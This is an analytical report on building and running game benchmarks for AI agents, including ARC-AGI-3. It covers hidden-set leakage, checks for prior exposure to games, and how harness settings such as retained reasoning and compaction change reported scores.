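That knowledge evidently didn't help much in early 2026. The best of the seven models tested averaged only 8.5% of the median human score across the games, even though the prompt described each game and play paused every second to let the models think. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a better player will gain more from knowing the original game. The most promising part of the project may be an optional step in which people propose new mechanics for a rebuilt game. The resulting variants would still be low-cost and could be new to any model.

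The second project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to develop search algorithms, which choose a move by simulating many possible continuations. To test the algorithms on games that had played no part in their development, the researchers built 360 games, mostly card and board games. They took the rules from Wikipedia articles on traditional games, and the language model turned each article into a working program.

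Li and colleagues admitted an article only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on each of six criteria, such as whether it fully defined the legal moves and the end of the game. They compared the articles and removed regional variants that differed only in name. When a program failed to compile, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to 100 times.

To check whether the programs followed the rules, the researchers ran the same process on 38 games that already had trusted implementations, including chess, Go and backgammon. They compared the legal moves in every position that came up in 10,000 playthroughs, and all 38 programs matched the trusted versions. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, 38 successes out of 38 still allow a failure rate of up to 7.6%, or about 27 of the 360 programs. The true number could be higher, because language models have seen far more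 about chess than about Achi, a Ghanaian alignment game among the 360.

Whether these games are new depends on what plays them. They are mostly suitable for testing Li and colleagues' search algorithms, which have no knowledge from Wikipedia, though some closely resemble games among the 50 used in development. For instance, the new games include Armenian draughts and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, while the development games include checkers and ordinary tic-tac-toe. The paper's claim that the algorithms generalise beyond human design biases goes too far, because people designed the rules of these games too. The same 360 games would be a poor test of novelty for an agent built on a language model, since the rules of every one are on Wikipedia.

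| Source of games | Who devises the rules | Who writes the program | How new to a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3's studio | Hired designers | Hired designers | New while the games stay secret |
| Rebuilt popular games | The original studios | A language model, with a person's corrections | New program, familiar game |
| Games from Wikipedia | Tradition, or the game's inventor | A language model, with automatic corrections | New program, published rules |

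A language model could also invent the rules, which would cost even less. Ying and colleagues warn that games generated without human involvement may lack meaningful structure or drift away from what people care about. The studio's checks for luck, similarity and human solvability would work just as well on these games, but the checks that involve people would then make up most of the cost.

### Who sees the hidden games

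A hidden game is never completely secret, because its developer knows it, and colleagues and about ten members of the public have played it. Across 110 hidden games, that makes around 1,100 plays by outsiders. A tester who remembers a puzzle is unlikely to compromise the test much, but a copy of the code or a full recording would. Lukas Donkers, the first developer the foundation hired for the project, told Push to Talk that if the private set leaked, AI companies could train on it.

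The semi-private games face a larger risk of leaking. To test a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has to send every screen to the company's servers, because the company doesn't give out the model. The foundation requires each company to agree not to keep any of this data, and it works with the companies to prevent accidental storage. But it can't inspect their servers, and it acknowledges that some risk of a leak remains.

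The 55 private games never leave the organisers' control. Entrants submit their code through Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and the organisers run it without internet access. This protects the games but limits which systems can enter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. The entry had nine hours on a single graphics card, so Frieder had to remove parts of the model and store much of the rest at very low numerical precision. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

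The two hidden sets therefore measure different things. Closed models are tested only on the semi-private games, and entries like Frieder's run on modest hardware. A company's score and an entrant's score can differ because of the games, the model or the computing power.

Each score on a leaderboard also reveals a little about the hidden tasks. The 2025 competition, on ARC-AGI-2, drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, an average of more than ten per team, and a team that keeps whatever raises its score gradually fits its system to those tasks. The organisers therefore used the semi-private tasks for the running scores and saved the private ones for the final ranking, just as validation seeds are kept separate from test seeds.

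Web access during a run can leak solutions to the agent and hidden games to outsiders. Leaked solutions are a serious problem for the public games, because recordings of people solving them are online. An agent should find nothing about a hidden game, but a search query that describes the game sends part of it to another company, and an agent that can post or upload files could send all of it. The foundation gives models no tools in its official tests, but it treats each company's system as a black box and can't rule out that the system uses its own tools. Testers who allow web access should at least record every request.

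### When to retire a set, and what a new one costs

Testers should retire a hidden set if they have reason to think it has leaked. As with published seeds, the best evidence is a lower score on fresh games of equal difficulty. The foundation could make this comparison for open models with its two hidden sets, because it can run those models on its own machines. Testing closed models on the private set would expose it, so a leak from the semi-private set would be hard to detect in the systems most likely to benefit from it.

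A test set also stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it, even if nothing has leaked, because it can no longer separate good agents from better ones. This now happens quickly. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, lasted until late 2025, when the leading models passed 90%. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% that year to 91.25% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the foundation is ending the format. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models went from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special setup. The winning competition entry scored 72.56%, so the private games are still a useful test for entries that run offline on limited hardware.

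Models went from almost nothing to 62.7% in less than six months, but building the games took longer. The foundation showed its first three games in July 2025 and released the full benchmark eight months later. A second set should be quicker to make, since the engine and the checks already exist, but someone still has to think of new games.

Outside testing and agent runs must each have cost far less than the wages of the eleven developers. Each test participant received $115 to $140 for a session and $5 for each game solved. If each of the 486 participants came once, the session fees add up to between $56,000 and $68,000 and the bonuses to at most $14,500, or about $400 to $600 in total for each of the 135 games in the benchmark. Running the agents costs a similar amount per game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of $26,000 for the 62.7% run, or about $470 per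 semi-private game.

Testers can make a set of games last longer by keeping a few finished ones in reserve and never showing them to any outside model. They can later use these games to check whether a high score on the older games holds up on new ones. Publishing retired games lets outsiders see what the hidden games were like and judge whether they were as new as the organisers said. The foundation planned to do this with the preview's three hidden games once the competition was over.

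## Checking whether the agent has met the test before

Few research groups can build their own secret games, so most test agents on games that other people have already played, filmed and written about. They then have to find out how much of each game the agent has encountered before. *Exposure* means any earlier contact with the test. It happens in five common ways, and leaving a game out of an agent's gameplay data prevents only the first.

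| Route | What it might look like for Minecraft | Closed by leaving Minecraft out of the gameplay data? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded play | Screen recordings with matching key presses | Yes |
| Guides and videos in pretraining | A wiki page of crafting recipes | No |
| Near-copies | A clone of the game under another name | Only if developers remove the clones too |
| Look-alike training | Thousands of generated block worlds with crafting tasks | No |
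| Developers' own knowledge | A prompt written after watching earlier agents fail in Minecraft | No |

An agent learns different things from recordings of a game than from text about it. A recording shows which keys chop down a tree, while a wiki page only explains that an axe requires wood. A model that has read a lot about a game may still play it badly, so a low score doesn't show that the game was new to it.

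Near-copies are the hardest kind of prior exposure to define. Ying and colleagues, who had a language model rebuild popular games, argue that knowing an original game does not reveal the exact layouts, controls or levels of the rebuilt one. They accept that no benchmark can rule out help from experience with related games.

### Minecraft and SIMA 2

The SIMA Team kept Minecraft out of SIMA 2's game training, but the agent started as a pretrained Gemini model. The team also mixed some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning to keep the agent from losing some of its language and vision abilities. The agent could therefore have seen text and pictures about Minecraft during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

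*SIMA 2* gives the abundance of Minecraft material as a reason for choosing the game, because the test could show how far the agent can draw on Gemini's existing understanding of Minecraft's visuals and vocabulary. The team suspects that SIMA 1 failed nearly all the Minecraft tasks partly because it lacked knowledge specific to the game, and links SIMA 2's much better result to Gemini's general knowledge.

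The Minecraft score therefore measures something like how well a person would play on their first try after reading the guidebook. The test is still demanding, since Gemini models without gameplay training failed at nearly all the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments. But we can't infer from the score how SIMA 2 would do in a game that nobody had written about. The ASKA score is better evidence of that, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

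### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the game's name, rules, maps and dialogue. A match shows that the model could have learned the material, but does not prove that it did. AI companies seldom release their training data, so outsiders search public collections of web text or the web itself instead.

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve games for *OmniGameArena* in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Before releasing them, they searched the web for the games' names, task phrases, rules and scoring events to make sure that none of these was already online.

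Searching text collections for a test and not finding it is weak evidence that a model has not seen the test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests language models on rules for invented languages, describes a search for pieces of those rules in several popular text collections, but notes that rigorously ruling out exposure would be a substantial research project in itself. The experiments may also have exposed a model to some of the material. Weeks after a pilot study, ChatGPT appeared to recall parts of the project, including fragments of at least one rule.

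Exact searches also miss paraphrases, translations and pictures. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares several checks on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A text search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. A second check, which tested whether six models could reconstruct the questions, flagged an average of 72.5%. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions but reproduced none exactly. The text search probably understates exposure, and the reconstruction check probably overstates it, because a capable model can guess part of a question it has never seen.

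### Asking the model about the game

Testers can also question the model, which requires no access to its training data. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked leading models how to progress through four Pokémon games. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly for the official games Red and Crystal, but fewer than 30% for Brown and Prism, two fan-made games with new regions and little documentation. GPT-5 knew, for example, that a player of Pokémon Red can get past the thirsty guards blocking the way into one city with a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store, which a first-time player has to discover.

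Ashok and colleagues then had a single agent, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play the games. On the first frame of Red, it set a goal of triggering a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In Brown, it wandered around the starting town for its first 100 steps and then got stuck in a loop, so it never obtained a Pokémon. Its play differed in the same way between Crystal and Prism.

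The agent's first goal in Red is strong evidence of exposure, since nothing in a single opening frame could have suggested it. The difference in progress is weaker evidence, because the opening of Brown may be harder. In Red, the player only has to try to leave town, while in Brown the player has to travel to a neighbouring town to find the professor.

*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of browser adventure games, reports ten questions about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of exposure or invented details on three of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none. Other questions could have given a different result. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, Claude could still know the answers to up to about a quarter of all such questions. Claude also played better than GPT-4o, which in one case knew what to do but failed to do it.

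A screenshot can replace the questions. Lin and colleagues showed a model, such as Gemini, images from several benchmarks and asked it to name each game and describe its rules. It named every game in the older benchmarks lmgame-Bench and ORAK, four of the six in BALROG, another older benchmark, and none of the twelve new games. It described the rules of every game in the older benchmarks, but also those of half the new games. Since the new games had never been public, the model must have worked out their rules from the pictures, perhaps using familiar genre conventions. It probably worked out some of the older games' rules the same way. Naming a game is therefore better evidence of exposure than describing its rules. Failing to name a game is only weak evidence that the model hasn't met it, because the model may have read about the game without ever seeing an image of it.

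### Does the knowledge raise the score?

An agent's earlier exposure to a test matters mainly if it changes the result. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) describes one of the most detailed attempts to measure this effect, using Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player catches witnesses in contradictions. Fans have published transcripts of the game online.

The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then used a language model to measure how close each version came to the real script. For comparison, the real scripts of the two cases have a similarity of 0.599 to each other. OpenAI's o3 came closest, with similarities of 0.863 on the first case and 0.904 on the second. Models that came closer to the script also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

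That correlation doesn't prove that remembering the script helped, because a more capable model may both remember more and reason better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came almost equally close to the scripts, but o1 scored 26 in the game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.

The researchers then tried to keep the models from relying on memory. They replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They told the models to forget the game, to give a cause, evidence and effect for every action, and to judge whether they were acting from memory. The table shows the correlations for six models. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

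| Similarity to the script compared with | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 0.87 (p = 0.024) | 0.62 (p = 0.192) |
| Leaderboard rank (1 is best) | −0.94 (p = 0.005) | −0.70 (p = 0.120) |

*lmgame-Bench* concludes that the correlation disappears after these changes, which overstates the result. The correlation weakened, but with only six models even a correlation of 0.80 would not be statistically significant. The changes may well have reduced the benefit of remembering the script, but these figures can't show that they removed it. The paper also found that the new ranking matched the quality of the models' reasoning, but that quality was judged by o3, one of the six ranked models.

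*lmgame-Bench* used a different test for Super Mario Bros. It shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order, 15 times each. The best models placed about 30% of the frames correctly, compared with 9% for random guessing. A model could do this without remembering the level, because Mario usually moves to the right and the scenery gives clues. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of −0.71 between one measure of ordering and rank. *lmgame-Bench* treats this correlation as insignificant and concludes that visual memory does not explain the rankings, but this test also has too few models to support that conclusion.

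A third test is more convincing. Five models described the opening level from memory, and the researchers compared the descriptions with one from a Mario fan site. The best description had a similarity of 0.75 to the site's, lower than the 0.84 between the site's own descriptions of the first and second levels. It was also about as close to the site's description of the second level as to that of the first. The models evidently knew what Mario levels are like in general but could not recite this one.

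The researchers did not run these checks on the benchmark's other four games, which include Tetris and 2048, because those games have so many possible positions that training data can hardly overlap with the test. An agent could still have memorised advice, such as keeping the largest tile in 2048 in a corner.

### Altering the game

One way to test for memory, as with Ace Attorney, is to change the details a model could remember while keeping the game playable. Renaming items and recolouring the screen remove cues that could connect the game with what the model has read. If an agent's score falls when "pickaxe" becomes "item 7", the agent was using the name, but not necessarily its memory of Minecraft, because the word's ordinary meaning would help someone who had never heard of the game. A lower score after recolouring is also ambiguous, since agents trained from scratch on a single platform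 game, with no outside knowledge, failed when its colours changed.

Testers can estimate how much a model's knowledge of Minecraft contributed to its score by making the same change to Minecraft and to a game the model is unlikely to have seen. If renaming the items lowers the score by 25 points in Minecraft and by 5 points in the other game, the 20-point difference is a reasonable estimate of that contribution.

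If the score doesn't fall, the model may have recognised the game in some other way. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which agents played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games without seeing the benchmark's name or the games' real codes. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games were public. According to the study, they might still recognise a game by how it looks or how it responds to actions.

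Reversing a familiar rule is a sharper test, because remembering the old rule makes an agent play worse. The developers of Pokémon accidentally created such a test. In the original game, a drink satisfies the thirsty guards, but in the remakes FireRed and LeafGreen the player needs a special item called tea. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the original and repeatedly concluding that it needed the tea. It spent many hours looking for the item, which does not exist in that version. Nothing in the original game suggests looking for tea, so the mistake is clear evidence that the model already knew about the remakes.

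In a second run, Google told the model to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear, partly to reduce such mistakes and partly to get a cleaner test of reasoning. An instruction like that may change how a model plays, but it is a weaker safeguard than changing the game, because it doesn't remove anything from the weights and a model may not be able to tell which of its ideas come from memory.

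For a test like SIMA 2's in Minecraft, testers could change an arbitrary rule, such as the pattern of planks and sticks that makes a pickaxe. An agent that immediately lays out the usual pattern is relying on memory, because an agent new to the game would have no reason to try it first. Reversing a sensible rule, such as needing a tool to dig stone, would be less informative, because any agent that has played other survival games might expect that rule. Testers should record the agent's first attempts as well as its final score, because an agent that remembers the usual pattern but quickly gives it up may still finish the task.

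### Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed games

Another approach leaves the games unchanged and compares scores on games the agent may have met with scores on games it has not. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on ten popular games from the 1990s and kept the names of three secret, choosing ones similar in difficulty to the other seven. The secrecy prevents developers from tuning an agent for those three games, but not exposure during pretraining, because popular games from the 1990s have guides and walkthroughs online. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides to virtually all video games may end up in training data.

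The scores were too low to compare. All seven models scored 0% on all three secret games, and the best two scored 0.48% overall because each reached the first checkpoint in one public game, Kirby's Dream Land. The models had only the raw screen, a basic description of the controls and objectives, and one run per game. They scored almost as badly in a version that paused each game while they thought.

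The ARC Prize Foundation ran a more informative experiment on the effect of developers' own knowledge. It hired researchers to write harnesses, the software around a model, while they could see only three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, with the same model throughout. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On bp35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

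The results on tr87 and bp35 show that help from people can transfer very unevenly, and can account for nearly all of a score where it does transfer. *ARC-AGI-3* presents them as evidence that a harness tuned to seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, but neither game was among the three the researchers could see.

When the hidden games are harder than the public ones, as in ARC-AGI-3, testers can use release dates and an older model to separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Suppose 100 games were released between the training cutoffs of an older model and a newer one, and another 100 after both cutoffs. Only the newer model's training data can include information about the first group, and neither model's can include any about the second. Each model plays each game once, with these invented results.

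| Games | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released between the two cutoffs | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Released after both cutoffs | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The newer model does 17 points better on the first group than on the second. The older model, which was not trained on text about either group, also does 5 points better on the first, so those games are probably a little easier. The remaining 12 points are the estimated effect of exposure.

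Even with 200 games, this estimate is very uncertain. If the results are independent, the standard error is about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 30. The testers would need about 235 games in each group for a 12-point difference to be statistically significant. Most game benchmarks have 6 to 135 games in total, so this kind of check can usually detect only a very large effect.

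*OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that write programs inside a game engine, describes a comparison of this kind. It tracks two groups of tasks across model generations and averages the changes within four families of models. Its main stated assumption is that, without exposure, better models would improve equally on both groups. This might be false if, for instance, newer models had become much better at a genre that is more common in one group. The method also can't detect exposure that both generations share, so it would be little use for Minecraft, because every recent model's training data probably includes text about that game.

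### Look-alike training and the ARC colours

All these checks look for signs that the agent has seen particular games or details of them. They can miss *look-alike training*, described earlier, in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of generated imitations of a benchmark's tasks. The training data would not contain the hidden tasks themselves, so a search would not find them and the model could not recite them.

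The method could still raise scores. Suppose every puzzle in a benchmark combines three of 30 basic rules, such as reflecting a shape or filling an enclosed area. There are 4,060 such combinations, so a developer who generates a million puzzles at random would cover each one about 246 times on average. The model would then have seen every combination of rules in the hidden test, even though every grid was new to it. It could solve a puzzle by recognising the combination, with little need to work anything out. If the hidden puzzles used a rule outside the 30, the training would help much less.

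This training can be legitimate. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition relied heavily on generated data, and its creators published their method. But such training makes the score a less reliable measure of how well a model handles tasks nobody prepared it for.

The main evidence that leading models have had this kind of preparation comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini 3 that reasons at length before answering. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are grids of coloured cells, but models receive them as lists of numbers. While checking the model's performance, the ARC Prize Foundation found that its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Picking two different colours at random from ten would give a 1 in 90 chance of matching both.

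The model had therefore almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is represented well enough in the model for it to infer the colours from the format of the numbers alone. This is one reason they also conclude that such data has helped models on the hidden tasks, whether by accident or by design.

Both explanations fit the evidence. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and many published papers and programs display its puzzles in colour, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web data without anyone training it for the benchmark. Training on millions of generated ARC puzzles could produce the same result. The colours also don't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzle. Renumbering the colours would be a useful test, because most ARC puzzles have the same solution whichever number stands for green. If the model's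 score fell sharply, as one network's did when Lehmann shuffled the colours of ARC-style games, part of its skill would depend on the familiar code.

*EMemBench* (2026), which tests how well agents remember what happened in a game, builds its questions from each agent's own play, so no list of answers can leak. The paper acknowledges that models could still learn the templates the questions follow, so new questions from a fixed generator only partly solve the problem of prior exposure.

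The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 counts training on look-alike games as overfitting and tries to keep systems trained this way off its official leaderboard. It can refuse to run a harness written for the benchmark, but it can't inspect how a company trained a closed model, so its main protection is that the hidden games differ from the public ones.

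## Running the test: controls, prompt, memory and action budget

Before the first run, testers must write or choose the harness that connects the agent to the game. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. Between July and September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 13.3% to 96.7% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the harness.

### What the agent sees and how it acts

A commercial game usually exposes only its screen, so an agent such as SIMA 2 plays from video frames, as a person does. This favours agents that have trained on pictures and gameplay. If a program can read the game's internal state, testers can send the agent a text description instead. The agent then doesn't have to recognise objects, but the text may reveal things a player couldn't see, such as a wolf behind a hill.

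In ARC-AGI-3, people see a picture and models receive the same picture as text, with one symbol per cell in 64 rows of 64. The text contains all the same information, but some relationships are harder to spot because two cells that touch vertically are 64 symbols apart. ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that the format is not what holds models back, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with it. That score shows the format is workable in that game, but the format could still hurt performance. In the 2026 competition, a team called Tufa Labs let its agent view the board as an image, as text or by zooming in on regions. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to images and better base models.

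The choice of controls favours some agents over others. Each ARC-AGI-3 game uses some of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. This short list suits language models, which can name an action more easily than they can steer with a keyboard and mouse. Keyboard and mouse controls suit agents trained on recordings of play, such as SIMA 2.

The harness also has to turn the model's reply into an action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes one that accepts either free text naming an action or a structured record containing exactly one. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness asks again and doesn't count the failed reply as an action. Counting it would make the test partly a measure of formatting. Free text can select the wrong action. The official prompt tells the model that the last action in its reply counts, so "ACTION1, because ACTION3 did nothing"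 would, read literally, press ACTION3.

Finally, games differ in whether they pause between the agent's actions. ARC-AGI-3 games change only when the agent acts, so a slow model can take as long as it needs to choose each action. A real-time game favours small, fast models, and a good score in a turn-based game doesn't predict how well the same agent would play in real time.

### What the agent knows, remembers and may spend

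The official ARC-AGI-3 prompt has five sentences. It tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, and explains how the harness handles its replies. It doesn't mention the benchmark, what the keys do or that the score depends on the number of actions. Leaving out the scoring rule favours agents that use few actions without being told to, while an agent given the rule might try fewer buttons.

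Asking a model to explain its reasoning can change the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal setup, so for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran the model separately in a mode that drew out fuller descriptions of its thinking. It kept those runs out of the official score, which was sensible because the official harness carries the model's replies forward, so longer explanations also give the model better notes to work from.

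Memory that lasts beyond one game is a bigger advantage. Agno, which makes software for building agents, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games from a cold start and 96.42 when it began with notes from GPT-5.6. If the notes covered the same games, the higher score is not zero-shot, because the agent started with another model's discoveries. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, to which outside developers submit their own systems, lists a score of 63.1% for an agent that carries learned weights from one game to the next. That result is not zero-shot either, because the agent trained on the test games.

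Testers usually limit the number of actions so that a lost agent doesn't run up a large bill. ARC Prize stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the human median number of actions. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needs more than that would earn less than 4% of the level's credit. This is true of the level itself, but a stopped agent also can't reach the later levels, which count for more. Suppose an agent playing a six-level game needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 and matches people on every other level. It would score about 91% without the limit and about 5% with it. The limit heavily favours agents that catch on early. A single budget for the whole game would cost about as much and be fairer to slow starters.

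### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. When OpenAI investigated the model's low scores in July 2026, it found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists human baselines for the public games that total 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 per level. Even a model that played as efficiently as people would typically be unable to see the start of a level before it was halfway through.

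OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products:

- *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the conversation, so it can build on its own plans and guesses.
- *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary, where the official harness would cut off the beginning.

The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

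The result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In May, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often noticed what a key did without turning it into a general rule, or beat a level without learning from it. In the game ka59, for example, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions but misunderstood what clicking did, and that mistake ruined its second level. Some of these failures may well have been the models' own. But an agent that can't remember its reasoning will look like one that can't learn, so testers should check what the agent could remember before judging its ability.

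### Why 38.3% does not beat 30.2%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 five days before OpenAI published its 38.3% result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put the two scores side by side, but OpenAI's comes from the public games and its own settings, while Opus 5's comes from the semi-private games and the official setup.

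GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are not enough to tell which model is better. If the new settings kept the ratio between those scores, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 5 would be ahead. If they kept the 5.5-point difference, it would correspond to about 33%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be ahead.

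It is unclear which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize now describes them as harder in its *Official Testing Policy* and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family, also scored higher on the public games (2.3% against 0.8%), so two of the few published pairs of scores fit the original description. Much stronger models might show a different pattern.

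### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to November 2026

The table lists notable scores on the semi-private games. Since September, ARC Prize has used two official setups. The *Standard harness* lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the model maker's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
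| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not labelled |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not labelled |
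| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per release without naming the harness, although the foundation promises clear labels in its testing policy. The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is evidently the Provider Adapter score, and the other unlabelled scores above 97% probably come from the same setup. Faisal confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%.

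A reader of that column will conclude that OpenAI's models went from 7.78% to 99.95% in two months. News outlets made the same comparison, including TNW, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement.

Progress has also been uneven among developers. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it had solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

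ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
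| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, the run with the most reasoning cost the least, probably because an agent that solves a game level sooner needs fewer turns.

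The Standard harness rewards good note-taking. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. A model that plays equally well but writes vaguer notes would score lower.

Each headline figure is the best result from six settings, and ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so both figures are slightly inflated, like the best of several checkpoint scores. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve runs in the table cost more than that, so the published policy does not describe how ARC Prize tested this model.

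### Harnesses written for the games

An outside developer can do much more than preserve a model's memory. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 public games in four harnesses. OpenAI ran the model with its own settings, and Zeng and colleagues ran it in Codex and Schema.

| Harness | What the model can use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Its own replies and recent history | 13.3% |
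| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and summaries of older history | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Files for notes, and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A tested program that simulates the game | 96.7% |

A general coding tool was enough to bring the model to 62.3%. The Duke harness worked similarly. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The harness is probably the Read-Grep-Bash Agent on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, a coding agent that searches its game logs and analyses them with Python. That agent scored 50.2% on the public games in March, when leading models scored at most 0.5% on the official leaderboard.

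Later results make bp35 look less like a permanent barrier. In Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.9% on it and Claude Fable 5 scored 93.5%. The models had also improved, so the harness can't account for all of the gain.

**How Schema works.** The model writes its understanding of the game as a program that predicts the next screen, and the harness helps it test and use that program:

1. The model writes or revises the program.
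2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. The model chooses a goal, and a search inside the program looks for moves that reach it.
4. The harness makes those moves in the real game one at a time, and drops the rest of the plan as soon as a prediction fails.

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time to measure what each contributes. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most actions. The score was 72.9% with the complete harness, 58.8% when the model kept its theory in ordinary prose, and 52.4% without the check on each move. In one level of ls20, the unchecked agent planned 43 moves, assuming it could reuse refuelling stations. The first move showed that a station had vanished, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy.

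Schema also benefits because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves made in the real game. In one ls20 level, a search expanded 2,496 positions inside the model's program to find a 15-step solution. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Comparing their action counts with Schema's is a fair way to measure how much each needed to interact with the game, but not their total effort.

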